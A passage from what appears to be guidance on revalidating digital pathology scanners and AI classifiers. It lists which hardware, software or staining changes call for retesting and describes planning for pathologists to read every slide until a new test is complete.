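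### When to test again

Some changes call for a new test even if the charts look normal:

| Change | Minimum test |
|---|---|
| New scanner model | The full protocol, from rescans to silent running |
| Another scanner of the same model, or a major repair | Reference slides on both devices, or before and after the repair |
| New firmware, compression, colour or focus settings | Reference slides before and after |
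| New classifier, foundation model or file converter | Old and new versions on the same stored images, with diagnoses |
| New stain or tissue preparation | Silent running on newly prepared slides |

If the reference slides show a clear shift, the laboratory should repeat the full protocol.

A scanner can change while keeping its name. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for two Leica scanners covers five new software features for the existing Aperio GT 450 DX. Staff need to scan the reference slides before installing such an update, because they may not be able to go back to the old version. The contract should require the supplier to announce updates, including updates to any software that handles the files between the scanner and the classifier. ArteraAI Breast, for example, converts Philips files to another format before analysing them.

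Until a new test is complete, the software should refer every slide to the pathologists. In the laboratory with 400 slides a week, they would have 320 more to read, so the laboratory needs a plan for the extra reading before it starts to rely on the software.
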